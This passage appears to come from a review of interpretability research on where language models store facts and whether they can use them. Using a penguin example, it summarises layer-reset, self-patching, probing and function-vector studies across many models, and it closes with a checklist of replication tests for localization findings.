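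Some tasks were harder to isolate than others. The isolation score averages the share of accuracy on the intended fact and task that survived the intervention, the change in accuracy on other facts in the same task, and the change in accuracy on the same fact in other tasks. A score of 0 means that the intervention completely removed the intended combination of fact and task and changed nothing else. The average was 0.21 for tasks with given options, including true/false judgments, and 0.11 for tasks in which the model produces the answer. True/false judgments scored highest, at 0.25, so the components behind "Can a penguin fly?" may be among the harder ones to separate from the rest.

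Written reasoning made the model less dependent on the components for a single task. In Gemma-2-9B, switching off the components for naming a landmark's country lowered accuracy on that task by 20% to 72% when the model answered directly, but by 12% to 30% when it reasoned first. Switching off the most damaging components from another task lowered accuracy by at most 8% for direct answers, but by 11% to 31% with reasoning. A model edited to answer "yes" to the penguin question might therefore still write "Penguins are flightless birds" and then answer "no".

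None of the tasks used animals, a reversed question such as "Name a bird that cannot fly", or a story. The mask experiments used only facts that the models knew well in every task. These experiments give good reason to expect differences between formats, but no estimate of how much the formats would overlap for questions about flight.

### Early and late learning sites

A story about a penguin usually requires the model to combine facts. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, studied two ways of combining a newly learned fact with an old one. In the first-hop case, the model learns that John Doe lives in Tokyo and must use that new fact first to work out that people in his city speak Japanese. In the second-hop case, the model learns that John Doe is the mayor of Tokyo and must name the mayor of the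 city that contains the Senso-ji temple, so it needs the new fact only after identifying the city as Tokyo.

A draft of the paper by Feng and colleagues gives results for OLMo-7B. They either trained the whole model and then reset some layers to their old weights, or froze those layers before training so that the model had to store the fact elsewhere. "Early" here means roughly the first two thirds of the layers. The table shows the average rank of the right answer, where 0 is best and guessing among the 20 options gives about 9.5:

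| Intervention | First-hop fact | First-hop inference | Second-hop fact | Second-hop inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| Reset early layers after training | 5.10 | 8.40 | 0.95 | 1.85 |
| Reset late layers after training | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 6.30 |
| Freeze early layers before training | 0.00 | 6.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Freeze late layers before training | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 6.60 |

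The model still learned the facts perfectly with either group of layers frozen. But when it could store the first-hop fact only in late layers, it could no longer use that fact to infer the language. This would make sense if the model retrieves the two facts in order, because once a late layer has retrieved "Tokyo", too few layers remain to look up "Japanese". Second-hop facts were useful for inference when stored in the late layers, and forcing the model to store them there even improved the inference, from 1.80 to 0.50.

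The same distinction would apply to penguins. If a model learns that Norrin's pet is a penguin, an early site should help it answer whether the pet can fly. If it learns the false claim that penguins can fly, a late site should help it apply the claim to the Linux mascot, which is a penguin. In both cases, we could not tell from the model's answer to the direct question which site it had used.

The model also needs components that can use the stored fact. Feng and colleagues taught OLMo-7B two invented relations, "dax" and "wug", such that anyone who "daxes" Tokyo also "wugs" the tiger. The model learned all the training examples whatever their order, but it could apply the rule to new people only if it was trained on the facts before their implications, or on both mixed together. Feng and colleagues explain that training on an implication can teach the model to extract a fact only if the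 model has already stored that fact. The final paper also reports this effect in models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families.

Feng and colleagues note that the inferences often appeared only at certain learning rates, so the benefit of each site may depend on how researchers train the model.

### Facts that a model can recall but not use

In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) studied this failure in six Qwen and Llama models with about one to eight billion weights. They taught each model 1,000 biomedical facts, such as which gene a tissue expresses and which drug targets that gene. The models recalled at least 98% of the facts but answered only 8% to 18% of the questions that required chaining two facts, and larger models did little better.

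They used self-patching to test whether the information was present but in the wrong layer. They ran the model on a question it had failed, saved the vectors at the first subject's name in one layer, and inserted them at the same name in another layer. Because this adds no information from another prompt, if the answer becomes correct, the model already had the information it needed but did not use it.

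In Qwen2.5-3B, the share of chaining questions answered correctly rose from 11.4% to 54.2%. This is an upper limit, because a question counted as solved if any pair of layers worked, and a 36-layer model has 1,296 pairs. Inserting vectors from an unrelated question, as a control, raised the share to only 18.4%. But the control always used the same layer in both prompts, so it had only 36 chances to succeed, and the comparison exaggerates the benefit of using the right vector.

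Their comparison of positions is more informative. They took about 500 training runs in which Qwen2.5-7B had memorised the facts but never answered the chaining question, and patched different tokens:

| Position | Average score after patching |
|---|---|
| Name of the first subject | 0.64 |
| End token | 0.40 |
| Words for the first relation | 0.20 |
| Words for the second relation | 0.20 |
| Random position | 0.14 |
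| Start token | 0.05 |

Patching at the subject's name helped more than four times as often as patching at a random position, the baseline for patching without targeting the subject. In the animal task, this would suggest looking at the vector at "penguin" when a model can recall that penguins don't fly but can't use the fact. Patching at the end token scored 0.40, so the useful information wasn't confined to the name.

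The most successful patches took vectors from either early or late layers and inserted them into middle ones. Dai, Rao and colleagues conclude that the model stores the facts in different layers from those that do the reasoning. Part of the gain from late vectors may instead come from extra computation, because moving a vector from layer 27 to layer 18 sends it through the layers in between a second time.

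They also tested their explanation without patching, by training models to make their middle-layer vectors at the subject's name more like their later-layer vectors there. Accuracy on chaining questions rose from 9.6% to 18.7% in Qwen2.5-3B, and by about 20% of its original value in the two Llama models they tested. The same training on the tokens just before the name didn't help. The improvement supports their explanation of where the problem occurs, but the models still failed most of the questions.

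A model can fail to answer direct questions about facts it has memorised. In *Physics of Language Models* (2023), a model learned biographies of invented people with over 99% accuracy on the first token of each fact. It was then trained to answer questions about half of them. On questions about the other half, its accuracy was at or near zero, even when each person had appeared 1,350 times in training. Adding varied versions of the biographies to the training text improved accuracy. A localization experiment that used only these questions would have found nothing, although the facts were in the weights.

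*Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (2025) derives a similar failure mathematically for a very small model. Later training need not revisit every fact, but stored facts can remain inaccessible in the new format if that training covers too few of the combinations of relation and template in which the model first learned them. Because the model has only one layer, it can't be used to study how facts move between layers, so the proof explains the effect of wording better than the effect of depth.

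How well a linear method can read a fact from a model may help predict whether the model can use that fact. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) distinguishes "active" facts, which the model can use to infer other things, from "inert" ones, which it can only recall. The inferences follow statistical rules that have exceptions, much like "birds fly". Linear readability before fine-tuning predicted these inferences better than recall did, even after controlling for recall, the size of the relation and how often the subject appears. Probes could therefore be useful even if they don't show where a fact is stored. For example, a researcher could test whether flight is easier to read for animals whose flight the model uses in stories than for those whose flight it can only recall.

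### The same method on 36 models

Most localization studies use only a few models. In *Steering off Course*, Queiroz Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested how well two methods based on activation patching carry over to other models. They tested up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion weights, on 11 tasks, including antonyms, translation and countries' capitals.

Both methods try to capture a task in a vector. A model normally learns what to do from examples in the prompt, such as "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo". A task vector is the residual stream at one layer after the model has read such examples. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads. The researchers insert one of these vectors into a prompt without examples and check whether the model performs the task anyway. The table gives the share of model-task combinations that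 reached at least a given fraction of the accuracy with five examples:

| Method | Half | Three quarters | 90% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, standard settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, best settings found | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector, best layer | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

The results in the second and third rows are optimistic, because Queiroz Da Silva and colleagues chose the best settings for each combination after seeing the results. Even so, many combinations fell well short. The best layer and the number of heads needed varied widely between models and tasks. For capitals in Mistral-v0.3 7B, function vectors had little effect until they included 128 heads, about 10% of the total, and kept improving up to 512, about half. A researcher who studied only a model where ten heads were enough might have concluded that a few heads handle the task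 in general.

These vectors represent the task "give the capital", not the fact that Paris is the capital of France, so the study doesn't show that the locations of facts vary as much. Task vectors did work reasonably well in all seven models with at least 13 billion weights, and a small number of heads worked best for several kinds of task. The researchers found no clear pattern linking the results to the models' architecture, such as the number of layers or heads, so nobody can predict from a model's design whether a result from another model will apply to it.

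### What a study has to repeat

A researcher who finds that layers 3 to 8 at the last subject position matter for "Can a penguin fly?" can test how general the result is by changing one thing at a time:

| What to change | Example | What a different result would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Are penguins able to fly?" | The location depends on the sentence |
| Task | "Name a bird that cannot fly", or a story | The location depends on the kind of answer |
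| Subjects | Animals that played no part in choosing the layers | The choice fitted the original animals |
| Model | Other families and sizes | The location belongs to one model or family |

The new animals need to include exceptions, such as a flightless bird that the researcher didn't use in the search. Otherwise, the location could appear to generalise only because the model infers the answer from the animal's class. If the search selected individual neurons for the penguin, they shouldn't work for the ostrich, so their failure on the ostrich wouldn't count against the finding. The new animals would then test the more general claim that a search in the same layers will find suitable neurons for each animal.

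Researchers comparing two tasks should measure how much the components found for each overlap, and also switch off one task's components and test the model on the other. If switching off the components found for the yes/no question also stops the model from writing in a story that the penguin swam, the two prompts depend on some of the same components, even if separate searches found mostly different sets. If the story is unaffected, the researchers should check that the model could continue it sensibly before the intervention, and that it didn't recover the fact by writing out its reasoning.

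Neuron and layer numbers don't correspond across models, so comparisons need a measure such as relative depth. Layer 8 of 32 and layer 9 of 36 are both a quarter of the way through. The researcher should choose a range of depths using the first model and test the same range on the others. Every model has a best layer, so choosing it again for each model would not show that the range carries over.
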